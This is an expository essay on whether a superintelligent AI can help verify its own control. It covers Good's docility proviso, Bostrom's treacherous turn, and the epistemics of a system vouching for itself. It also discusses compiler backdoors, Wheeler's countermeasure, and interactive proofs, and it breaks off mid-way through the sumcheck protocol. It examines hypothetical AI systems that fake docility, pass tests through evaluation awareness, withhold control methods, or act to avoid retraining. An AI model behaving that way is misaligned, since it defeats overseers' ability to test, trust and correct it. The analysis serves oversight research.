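# Whether a superintelligent system can be trusted to help verify its own control

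## Good's condition that the machine tell us how to control it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, disagree about whether people could keep such a machine under control. One old proposal is to ask the machine for help, because a machine that understands much more than its makers may also understand how they could control it. The British statistician Irving John Good briefly stated this proposal in 1965 and made the whole benefit of the invention depend on the machine giving that help. The question has since become more practical, because AI companies now use their models in research on making later models safe.

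### The sentence and its second half

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine, now usually called superintelligent, as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most of the monograph is about the brain, but in a few lines near the start Good argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people are. Since people had managed to build the machine, it should be able to build a better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", on the condition that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

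The condition matters even if the intelligence explosion is slow or never happens, because a single machine whose work people can no longer check is enough to create the problem.

Many readers know Good's sentence about the last invention without its proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, the filmmaker James Barrat observed that quotations almost always omit two of Good's statements: the proviso about docility and the opening line of the paper. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on this risk, and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* both end the sentence before the proviso. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving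 John Good’s* includes the opening line but also omits the proviso. Good himself left docility out of his conclusions, where he repeated that the machine would be the last invention people need make and gave the intelligence explosion as the reason.

The proviso makes Good's forecast of what technology will do for people depend on the machine telling them how to control it, and Good did not claim to know how to bring that about. Barrat reads Good as believing that people will not know how to control the machine at all, so the machine will have to tell them.

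The paper opens with the line "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Barrat connects it with the nuclear arms race and wars of the period, and with Good's belief that only better thinking could save people from the problems they had made. If survival depends on building the machine early, delay is dangerous. But if the benefit depends on the machine's docility, it is also dangerous to build it before anyone knows how to make it docile, and haste leaves less time to find out. Good did not try to resolve this conflict. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes, which another writer had put at 100,000 million pounds or more. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might be negative, and mentioned the possibility that the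 human race would become redundant.

### Good before and after 1965

Six years earlier, Good had proposed a different safeguard. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), an IBM research report that grew out of a December 1958 lecture, discusses at length early artificial neural networks and how closely their designers should copy the brain. On page 17, Good predicted that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would follow, people would hand all scientific and technological problems over to machines, and nobody would need to work. He wrote that whether the result was a Utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings".

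Researchers now call that safeguard alignment. A system is aligned if it has the aims its makers intended, and misaligned otherwise. A misaligned system need not be malicious. MIRI gives the example of a machine with the goal of maximising human happiness, which might do so most easily by rewiring people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Good's 1965 proviso belongs to a different safeguard, called oversight, in which people, or systems acting for them, judge what an AI system does and correct it. Under his condition, the method of oversight comes from the system that people are overseeing. This also involves alignment, since a machine that willingly explains how to control it already has at least one of the aims its makers wanted.

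Good's 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, written for a collection he edited, came between the report and the monograph. In it he imagined builders who begin with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard, go on at much greater expense to that of a human baby, and for a little more money reach "the baby Newton and better". They would then teach the machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not, and he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He again set conditions, writing that "properly 'motivated'" machines could give useful political and economic advice, which would be needed to make up for the unemployment and overpopulation they would cause. People would benefit provided that the suggestions were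 "sensible", but he did not explain who would judge this.

One remark in the essay shows the thinking behind the later proviso. Several machines would have to communicate with one another, and Good saw no need for people to work out how, because the machines would suggest the method themselves. It is reasonable to delegate this, since people would notice if messages failed to arrive. But they may not discover a flaw in a method of control until they need to use it. Good also thought there should eventually be only one of these "oracles", under the control of the United Nations, since separate machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines would meet and decide to connect themselves into one. He did not seem troubled that the machines would make this decision, or that people would then have no second machine to compare with the first.

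Alan Turing, who had worked with Good on breaking German codes during the war, had earlier described a form of control that does not depend on the machine's cooperation. In a 1951 radio talk, he supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", and said that even then people should, as a species, feel "greatly humbled". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks quotes the passage in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019) and presents it and Good's paper as the two sources of the idea of superintelligence. A switch works whatever aims the machine has, but only if people can still reach it and recognise when to use it. Recognising the moment gets harder the further the machine's plans go beyond what its owners can follow.

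Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's sentence with its proviso in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He remarked that Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge wrote, would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also doubted that people could confine the machine or bind it with rules. He argued that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his captors would find a way out over years of his own time. Rules strict enough to work, he added, would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

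The comparison with animals is weaker than it looks, because rabbits did not design people or influence what people want, while the builders of a machine have at least some influence on its aims. Vinge partly granted this. He wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", and that a creature made from scratch might be more benign than one with a violent history. He is still right that nobody should expect a machine to be docile just because it is intelligent, so its builders would have to make it docile.

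Good later became more pessimistic than he had been in print. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he wrote a short biography of himself in the third person. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but Barrat obtained a copy years later from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant. In it Good recalled his opening line about survival, described it as a product of the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings. His worry was about rivalry among the builders, and he did not claim that a machine would refuse to help or would lie.

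### Four demands in one clause

Good's condition requires the machine to know how people can control it, and to be willing to tell them truthfully. It also requires people to be able to understand the answer and put it into practice. The word "docile" covers the machine's willingness and truthfulness, but Good took the other requirements for granted.

An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be better placed than any person to find a way for people to control it, if one exists, but it would not necessarily know of one. Being very good at something is also different from knowing how one does it. Good recalled in 1959 that one of the best breast-stroke swimmers at his old school, an exceptionally intelligent boy, could not put his swimming into words. A machine made from a large neural network, the design that Good favoured and that AI companies later adopted, might similarly be unable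 to describe its own aims. Its advice might also go out of date. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and declined to guess what principles they would use, so instructions for controlling one machine might be useless for its successor.

Good partly answered a related question, whether a machine would be willing to design its successor. He mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought the builders could get round this by letting the machine improve itself gradually, which would satisfy both sides. It is hard to see a similar bargain over control. People want control for the occasions when the machine's aims differ from their own, and on those occasions a machine that pursues its own aims has a reason to withhold the method.

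If the machine refused to say how to control it, its makers would at least know something was wrong, but they could not tell a complete, readily given false answer from a true one unless they could have found the answer themselves. A failure of truthfulness is therefore harder to notice than a failure to meet any of the other three demands, which is why the machine's statements about itself may be worthless as evidence.

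The demand that people understand the answer becomes harder to meet as the machine improves. Good reckoned that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, an amount that a machine of his day could already store. He hoped that ordinary language would close the gap, because the instructor could use it to teach the machine rapidly and the machine could later use it to teach the instructor. But in a note to the 1962 essay, he recalled his earlier suggestion that a machine has made a judgement when it has made a decision whose logic its designers did not fully understand. People can obey advice of that kind, but they cannot fully follow the reasoning behind it. In another 1951 radio talk, Turing had predicted that intellectuals would have plenty to do just working out what the machines meant.

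Somebody then has to act on the advice. If the machine truthfully and intelligibly advises running it more slowly, or leaving out some ability that customers want, a company or country with a rival close behind may refuse. People could then lose control even though the machine had done everything Good asked of it. Vinge makes the same point about strict rules, and this is where Good's remark about competition most weakens his own proviso.

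### The dilemma and the cases it leaves out

Even if people could understand and apply any answer they received, the machine's advice about control would do little good, because they could trust it only when they hardly needed it. A docile machine tells its makers the truth, including the truth about its own faults, and helps them stay in charge, so it seems to need little control. A machine that is not docile needs control badly, but its makers cannot rely on its advice, since it may have chosen that advice for its own purposes. They also do not know which kind of machine they have, because both may offer advice when asked.

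The argument makes two assumptions that are too strong: that docility is all or nothing, and that people can only either believe advice or not. The cases these assumptions leave out are why it is worth asking whether Good's condition can be met.

A machine might be only partly docile. It might describe most of its workings honestly but be evasive about a few, or answer every question truthfully but volunteer nothing, so that its makers learn only what they think to ask. Such a machine would still need control, and its honest advice could help its makers control it, but they would have difficulty telling which advice was honest.

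The machine might also be docile only temporarily. A machine that really is docile can lose that trait when it redesigns itself. Its advice from before the change would be genuine, and people could use it to guard against the change. A more worrying possibility is that the machine is only pretending to be docile. MIRI points out that weak AI systems with many different motivations could serve those motivations best by faking benevolence until they are powerful, which would make safety testing very hard. A misaligned system that behaves well in order to be trusted is called deceptive or, in more common slang, a schemer.

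The best-known account of a deceptive AI is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong. Wilks considers this closer to science fiction than to an analysis of AI, and objects that Bostrom doesn't explain where values hostile to people would come from. He adds that people have generally worshipped their supposed creator, and finds it at least as plausible that a superintelligence would feel something similar about humanity. This objection counts against a confident forecast of hostility, but it does less harm to MIRI's argument, which doesn't require hostility. In that argument, the machine needs only an aim that its makers would correct if they saw it, and enough understanding to realise this. Both arguments rest on plausibility, and neither establishes how probable a deceptive system is.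 But the mere possibility of one weakens good behaviour as evidence, because a deceptive system would act like a docile one for as long as that served its aim.

A docile machine can also be mistaken. It may sincerely recommend a method that does not work because it has misunderstood the question or itself, even if it surpasses every person in intelligence. An honest mistake is easier to deal with than a lie in one respect, since the machine will not hide the evidence and may help look for the error. But if its makers cannot follow its reasoning, they may adopt the faulty method with complete confidence.

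People often use information from sources they do not trust. A householder who suspects a locksmith can still try the key he hands over. If it turns the lock, the key works, whatever the locksmith intended, but the test does not show whether he kept a copy. Advice about controlling a superintelligence would probably contain both kinds of claim. People could test some claims with much less effort than it took to discover them, but others would concern what the machine would do in circumstances that nobody could safely arrange. Computer scientists call the stronger party in such an exchange the prover and the weaker party the verifier. The prover argues for a claim, and the verifier checks it without having to trust the prover. If a superintelligence is the prover and people are the verifier, Good's condition requires docility only for claims about control that people cannot check.

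## When a system's word about itself counts as evidence

The hard cases for Good's condition are claims that people cannot check, and a simple argument suggests that a machine's help with those claims is worthless. Suppose the makers of a system, S, want to know whether it is safe. Once S is more capable than they are, their best evidence about it comes through S's own answers, explanations and the tools it builds for them. That evidence is good only if S is honest. But S's honesty is part of what they want to find out, so they would have to answer much of the question before they could use the evidence.

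### The four premises

The premise that the makers need to know whether S is safe is too strong for most decisions. A company that wants S to write software on an isolated computer needs to know only that harm is sufficiently unlikely in that job, with those people watching. People can often determine that without asking S. They need to know whether S is safe in general only when they consider giving it a position from which they could not remove it.

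What S tells people is different from what they can observe about it, and the premise that the best evidence comes through S conflates the two. A doctor can learn a good deal about a patient who lies about his drinking, because a blood test does not depend on the patient's honesty. The makers of S can similarly watch what it does, keep records of how they trained it and examine its network. But the more capable S becomes, the more tempting it is to have S run these checks and interpret the results, and then the evidence does depend on S. The makers' choices therefore partly determine how far the premise is true.

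The weakest of the four claims is that evidence from S is good only if S is honest. If S reports a fault in itself that will lead its makers to restrict it, they should take the report seriously even if S is often dishonest, since a dishonest system would usually have kept quiet. S can also give useful evidence unintentionally if it lies badly. A report is evidence for a claim when S would be less likely to give it if the claim were false, whether because S is honest or because it fears being caught.

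S's honesty is part of what the makers want to know, but they can check some of it separately by asking S questions they already know the answers to. However, a system that wants their trust has the most reason to be honest on those questions.

So the argument holds when the only evidence is S's word and S would say the same thing whether or not it was safe. The argument does not show that a suspect system can never help establish its own safety.

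### The driver who checks her petrol gauge by reading it

Self-vouching means using a source's own outputs as evidence that the source is reliable, which philosophers discuss as the bootstrapping problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces the objection to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who compared it to trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, when he would say yes either way.

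The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a less obvious case in 2000. A driver called Roxanne has a reliable petrol gauge, but she has no reason to think it is reliable and no other way of telling how much petrol she has. In the version in Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), the gauge reads "full" on the first day, so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the reading and the tank agree. On the second day the gauge reads a quarter, so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and notes that they agree again. After ten days she has a perfect record of agreement and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

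Almost nobody thinks she has learned this. She checked the gauge only against its own readings, so a gauge that was stuck or moved at random would have had the same perfect record.

The case troubles philosophers because Roxanne's reasoning seems justified under some respectable theories of knowledge. Reliabilism holds, roughly, that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, the gauge is reliable by stipulation, and so is generalising from many instances. The philosopher Titelbaum, who sets out her reasoning line by line, considers this a serious problem for reliabilism. Stewart Cohen named the wider problem "easy knowledge" in 2002. He argued that if a theory allows people to gain knowledge from a source before they know the source is reliable, it makes knowledge of that reliability too easy to get. Cohen later wrote that the problem takes essentially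 the same form for theories that base justification on evidence.

The obvious fix is to require that people know a source is reliable before they learn anything from it, but this leads to circular reasoning or to no knowledge at all. To know that a source is reliable, people must already know that some of what it told them was true. They can learn this only from the same source or from another whose reliability they must also establish first, and nobody has an endless supply of sources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there seems to be no completely satisfactory solution.

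Barnett argues, with some qualifications, that Roxanne goes wrong at the start, because the later steps are hard to reject. On his view, she is not justified in believing that the tank is full just because the gauge reads "full". Suppose she were justified in believing this on the first day. She can see what the gauge reads, so it would be odd for her to doubt that the reading was correct. If she may believe this each day, it would be odd to doubt that the gauge made no errors in ten days, and odder still to accept that and suspend judgement on whether the gauge is reliable.

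If Barnett is right, a source of unknown reliability deserves no trust, whether the subject is itself or something else. This matters for Good's proposal because if a machine's makers cannot rely on its bare statement that it is docile, they also cannot rely on its bare statement that a certain method of control would work on its successor.

Barnett also describes Raymond, a visitor to an island of knights, who answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves, who answer every one incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. Raymond asks an islander whether he is a knight, hears "yes" and believes it. Suppose he asked six islanders, two of each kind. Both knights and both knaves would say "yes", and on average one of the fools would too. Two of the five who said "yes" would be knights, so a "yes" raises the chance that the speaker is a knight from 33% to 40%. The chance rises only because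 some fools say "no", and the answer doesn't help Raymond tell a knight from a knave.

A visitor could expose a knave, who always lies, by asking whether two and two make four. A deceptive AI system would be harder to catch because it could answer correctly whenever the visitor might know the answer, and lie only when he had no way to check.

### Trusting the senses in the same way

One reply is that people vouch for their own eyesight much as Roxanne vouches for her gauge, and nobody proposes to stop relying on eyesight. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines someone who believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Another person could look out of the window to check, but that relies on eyesight again, and so does looking at a photograph. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from the source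 itself. He thinks it plausible that sense perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic.

This circularity differs from assuming the conclusion outright. A list of occasions on which someone saw a tree and there was a tree does not include the statement that eyesight is reliable. A person relies on eyesight to draw up the list, but Alston argues that the list can still justify trusting eyesight, provided that people can be justified in believing there is a tree in front of them without first proving that their eyes work. The list cannot persuade someone who really doubts eyesight, because that person would not accept any of the entries.

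Alston recognized that this is a weak claim. In a later book, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he remarked that the same could be said of gazing into a crystal ball. If crystal balls are reliable, their record can show that they are, so the claim does not help anyone tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones.

The makers of a powerful AI system are in the position of the person who doubts. They have specific grounds for suspecting that the system might mislead them, and consulting it again does not remove those grounds. But they have an advantage over someone checking the senses, because they can learn about the system without using it, while nobody can learn about the physical world without using the senses. Even checking one sense against another, though circular, can reveal an error, which Roxanne's procedure could not. Someone who reaches for a glass and finds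 nothing there has learned something about his eyes.

Alston's definition also suggests a limit on how far people should rely on an AI system. The system would become a basic source for its makers if every good argument for trusting it used something it had supplied, such as its analysis of the test results or the software that recorded them. They would then be no more able to question the system than to question their own eyes, and would have much less reason to trust it. They can prevent this by running some tests and keeping some records without the system, even if it could do both better.

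### What a novice can go by

A patient whose two doctors disagree faces a more ordinary version of the problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone who cannot judge a subject himself can reasonably trust one expert more than another. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third-party assessments (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

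The arguments are often too technical for the novice to assess, but he may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a modest sign of greater expertise. He trusts quick, smooth replies less, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing more. This warning applies even more to a language model, which companies train to write fluently whether or not it is right.

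Interests are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Sponsors' interests can affect results even if no researcher lies. If a company will release an AI system that seems safe but retrain one that does not, the system has a stake in its safety assessment if it has any aim that retraining would change. The company waiting to sell the system has a stake too, so both may want the system's report on itself to be favourable.

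Goldman thinks that past records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can judge them because a claim that is beyond him at one time can be obvious to him later. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone outside there will be able to tell. Someone who often predicts such things correctly must know something that others do not. The novice can judge an air conditioner repairer in the same way, by checking whether the air gets cold.

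A record of this kind can establish that an AI system is highly capable, as it already does for many tasks. It is much weaker evidence of honesty, since a deceptive system would build up the same record. People also can't test the system's most important prediction, that it will remain docile when nobody can switch it off, until they can no longer switch it off.

Credentials from a third party can carry over some of what that party knows, as long as it did its own checking. The agreement of other experts has the same limitation, and here Goldman's analysis is mathematical. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, yet a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing a thousand of them. This remains true of a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, if he is just as likely to agree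 when the guru is wrong. If X and Y are two experts and H is the claim, Y's agreement adds something only when

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Y might meet this condition by running a separate experiment, or by checking X's reasons for faults that X had missed. The number of experts who agree therefore matters less than how they came to agree. A thousand copies of one AI model that all declare it safe are in nearly the same position as the guru and his followers.

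### How far a report should move the odds

Goldman's inequality comes from a general rule for weighing evidence. The strength of a report is the probability of getting it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. This is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies whatever odds a person held beforehand:

odds that S is safe, after the report = odds before × P(report | safe) / P(report | unsafe)

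If a safe machine and an unsafe machine would both be certain to say "I am safe", the probability of hearing it is 1 in either case, and the ratio of the two probabilities is also 1. Someone who began by giving the machine a 50% chance of being safe stays at 50%. This calculation doesn't assume that the machine is honest. The statement isn't evidence of safety because the machine would have made it either way, and Roxanne's perfect record had the same flaw.

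A test that an unsafe machine sometimes fails is more useful. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a safe machine always passes a certain check and an unsafe one fails it 30% of the time. A safe machine is then 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. One pass raises a person's confidence that the machine is safe from 50% to about 59%. That is a small gain, but ten passes on independent checks, whose failures do not share a cause, raise the odds from even to about 35 to 1, or 97%.

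If all ten checks share one blind spot, a machine that passes the first will pass the rest, so the other nine passes add no evidence. The first pass lowers the chance that the machine is unsafe from 50% to 41%, where it stays after all ten. People who treated the checks as independent would believe it had fallen to 3%.

Real checks are likely to fall between these extremes, and even a small overlap weakens the evidence more than one might expect. Suppose that nine in ten unsafe machines each have an independent 30% chance of failing each check, but the tenth can pass every check of this type. Ten passes then raise the probability that a machine is safe from 50% to about 89%, instead of the 97% they would give if all unsafe machines had that 30% chance of failing. More passes of the same type cannot raise it above 91%, because some unsafe machines always pass, so only a different type of check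 could raise it further.

The starting estimate also matters. Someone who initially gave the machine a 10% chance of being safe would end at about 80% after ten independent passes, while someone who started at 50% would end at 97%. They would agree about the strength of the evidence but might still disagree about whether to switch the machine on.

The numbers to put in the formula are hard to choose. Testers can estimate how often a check catches faults they planted, but those may be easier to find than faults a capable system is hiding. The probability that an unsafe superintelligence would fail a given test is therefore partly a guess about a kind of system nobody has observed. Using the formula still makes people state that guess, and it shows them which guess matters most.

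### The treacherous turn

In Bostrom's "treacherous turn" scenario, an AI cooperates only while it is weak. In terms of the calculation, he claims that greater capability pushes the likelihood ratio for good behaviour towards 1. A weak misaligned system may fail tests because it does not know what the testers want or cannot produce it. A stronger one knows what they want and can produce it, so it passes as often as a safe system would.

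If the next unsafe machine in the illustration were better at hiding and failed each check 3% of the time instead of 30%, ten independent passes would raise the testers' confidence that a machine is safe from 50% to only about 58%, slightly less than a single pass did before. They would need about 117 passes to reach 97% again.

Bostrom adds that people could draw the wrong lesson from experience. He imagines years in which more intelligent systems, such as self-driving vehicles, have fewer accidents, until it seems well established that smarter AI is safer. That would be true of systems whose only fault is clumsiness. But failures would also become rarer if misaligned systems were getting better at passing tests, so the trend alone can't show whether systems are becoming safer.

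The claim assumes several things about the system. It must have an aim that lasts beyond the test and that behaving well now will help it achieve later. It must see that it has a reason to hide this aim, and it must have some idea when its makers are watching, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. It must also keep up the deception without a mistake, perhaps for years and across many copies. A system clever enough to try this but not clever enough to succeed might be caught, so the ratio need not move smoothly towards 1. There could be a period in which deception is common and detectable, and people would learn a lot if they looked for it then.

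Bostrom's argument also concerns evidence from behaviour. It applies much less to evidence that the system cannot easily control, such as measurements of what happens inside its network while it answers. These measurements may improve as systems do. The ratio would then depend on whether systems are better at hiding things than the measurements are at revealing them, which the argument does not settle. It does give a good reason not to assume that tests which worked on a weaker system will work on a stronger one. As a forecast, it is only as reliable as its assumption that capable systems will have lasting aims their makers did not intend.

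### A compiler that hides its own flaw

Software engineers have faced a simpler version of this problem, in which a tool hides a fault in itself and passes it on to its replacement. A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into the machine instructions a computer runs. Engineers normally produce a new version of a compiler by running its source code through the old one.

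In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how someone could hide a backdoor in a compiler without leaving any trace in its source code. An attacker first alters the compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password of the attacker's choice. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so the attacker adds a second alteration, which recognises when the compiler is translating a compiler and inserts both alterations into the result. The attacker compiles this version once, then deletes both alterations from the source code. The source code now looks normal, but any compiler built from it using the altered compiler still contains both alterations. Thompson concluded that reading source code, however carefully, cannot protect people from untrusted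 code.

The trap only has to recognise two programs, which takes no intelligence. It works because people use the suspect compiler to build its supposedly clean replacement.

David A. Wheeler worked out an answer in detail in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. He takes the suspect compiler's source code and translates it with a second compiler from somewhere else. If both compilers are sound, the result should do the same job as the suspect compiler, since it comes from the same source code, but its instructions will differ because two compilers rarely translate the same text in the same way. Wheeler then uses this new compiler to translate the source code again and compares the output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit. If the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its own source, the two files should be identical. A hidden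 trap would show up as a difference. Wheeler tested the method on the widely used GCC compiler and on a deliberately corrupted compiler, and it detected the corruption.

The second compiler does not have to be trustworthy in general. It may be slow, full of unrelated faults, or even contain a trap of its own, as long as that trap does not affect this comparison. To defeat the method, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. Wheeler's answer to Thompson thus depends on the same independence that Goldman asked of his experts, and it gets a very strong result from one independent check.

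The method also requires that the source code be available, that the process give the same output every time, and that the engineers know how the suspect compiler was originally made. Even then, a match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. Somebody still has to read the source code to see whether it is harmless, and the method is valuable because it makes that reading worth doing.

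Present AI systems offer little of this. A trained network has no source code that people could read to learn what it will do. The closest equivalent is the training data and the training program, and a person could read all of it without learning what aims would result. Large training runs seldom produce exactly the same network twice, and two networks trained on the same data can differ in every number while behaving much alike, so a difference between their numbers is no sign of tampering. Makers could compare the behaviour of two systems instead, but only on the cases they think to try, and a trap like Thompson's responds to a case they did not think of.

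A second, independent system is also harder to find than a second compiler. Companies train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, sometimes using one another's outputs, and researchers have measured how often the models' errors coincide.

Wheeler's method can still protect the ordinary software around an AI system. If a model writes the program that will train or test its successor, engineers can read that program and build it with tools the model never touched. They can then confirm that they are running the program they read, without having to decide whether the model that wrote it is honest.

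## Checking an answer without trusting its source

Checking a program that a suspect AI model wrote is practical only if it takes much less skill or work than writing the program did. For many mathematical questions, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check 83 and 97 by multiplying them. If a thousand-digit number is the product of two large primes, no known method would let today's computers find those primes in a human lifetime, but a phone could check them in an instant.

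A certificate is evidence supplied with an answer that lets a verifier check it without trusting its source. For example, a verifier can check two proposed factors of a number by multiplying them, whether they came from a friend, an enemy or a lucky guess. But many answers have no short certificate. Someone who claims that White can force a win from a certain chess position cannot prove it by listing one sequence of moves, because Black might reply differently, and a list covering every reply would usually be too long to read. Computer scientists have found ways to check many such claims by letting the verifier make random choices that the prover cannot predict.

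### Freivalds' test

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two large ones is slow. The usual method takes n³ multiplications of single numbers for two matrices with n rows and n columns. Multiplying a matrix by a vector, a single column of n numbers, takes only n². In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds used this difference to check whether a matrix product is correct without recomputing it.

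Suppose a prover claims that A × B = C for matrices A, B and C. The verifier picks a random vector r, with each entry independently equally likely to be 0 or 1. It multiplies B by r, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with C times r. If C is the true product, the two results always agree.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), though the last number should be 50. If the coins give r = (1, 1), the verifier gets (41, 93) from A and B but (41, 94) from C, and rejects the claim. If they give r = (1, 0), it gets (19, 43) both ways and misses the error.

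A wrong product of any size passes one trial with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, the matrix AB − C contains some number d that is not zero, say in row i and column j. When the verifier multiplies this matrix by r, row i gives

d × r_j + t,

where t collects all the terms that do not involve r_j. Whatever the other coins have made t, the total is t if r_j is 0 and t + d if r_j is 1. These cannot both be zero, so at least one of the two equally likely results for that coin exposes the error. With new coins each time, a wrong product passes twenty trials with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, twenty trials take about 60 million multiplications, against a billion for working out the product by the usual method. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) extends this kind of checking to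 other calculations with matrices, and requires the verifier's work to be cheaper than any known way of computing the answer.

Ten passes on a safety test may be worth little more than one, because some unsafe machines might pass every test of that type. Here, no wrong product is certain to pass every trial, because the verifier tosses new coins for each one, which makes the trials independent. Twenty passes therefore multiply the odds that the product is right by at least a million, whatever the prover knows or wants. But the prover must state C before it learns r. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column of C without being caught.

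### Two graphs and a hidden coin

In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, the verifier questions the prover before deciding whether to accept, whereas Freivalds' verifier asks nothing after receiving the answer. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) describes two error rates for such a proof. The completeness error, c, is an upper bound on the probability that an honest prover fails to convince the verifier of a true claim. The soundness error, s, is an upper bound on the probability that any prover, honest or not, convinces the verifier of a false claim. A method has soundness when s is known and small, and repeating the questioning makes s smaller.

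The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the new names. How to show that they are not isomorphic is much less obvious, since the points of two graphs with only 20 points each can be matched in more than two billion billion ways.

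Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to check, with a few questions, a prover's claim that two graphs are different. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, renames its points at random, and shows the prover the result. It then asks which graph it started with. If the graphs are different, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess and will be wrong half the time. A false claim has about a one in a million chance of surviving twenty rounds. A person who cannot taste the difference between two wines could use the same method to test a friend who claims he can, by pouring the glasses out of sight.

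The verifier cannot tell whether the graphs are isomorphic, but it knows the correct answer to each question because it tossed the coin. The makers of an AI system can also ask it questions whose answers they already know, but a deceptive system may recognise those questions and answer them honestly. Recognising the test does not help the graph prover, because if its claim is false, the scrambled graph contains no information about the coin toss, and the prover could cheat only by seeing the coin. The verifier learns that the graphs differ but need not learn where or why, so the weaker party does not have to understand the stronger one's reasoning.

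In a public-coin interactive proof, the verifier picks each message at random from some set, and the prover sees each choice as the verifier makes it. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that any claim provable when the verifier hides its random choices is also provable when it reveals them, although the public-coin proof may be harder to follow.

### What a patient verifier can check

The theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir proved in 1990, establishes exactly which problems this method can handle. IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. As *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) states, the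 two classes are the same. PSPACE includes, for example, the question of who can force a win at chess on a board of any size, provided that the rules limit the number of moves to a polynomial in the size of the board. A verifier can therefore check the answer to this question even if it could never search all the lines of play.

The proof builds on the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial g in n variables, added up over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1, gives the total K. The sum has 2ⁿ terms, far too many for the verifier. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number p, and the exchange goes as follows:

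1. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, h(x), which it says is the sum over all the variables except the first.
2. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = K.
3. It picks a random number r, puts r in place of the first variable, and asks the prover to justify the value h(r) for the smaller sum that remains.
4. They repeat this until no variables are left, and the verifier works out g at that single point itself.

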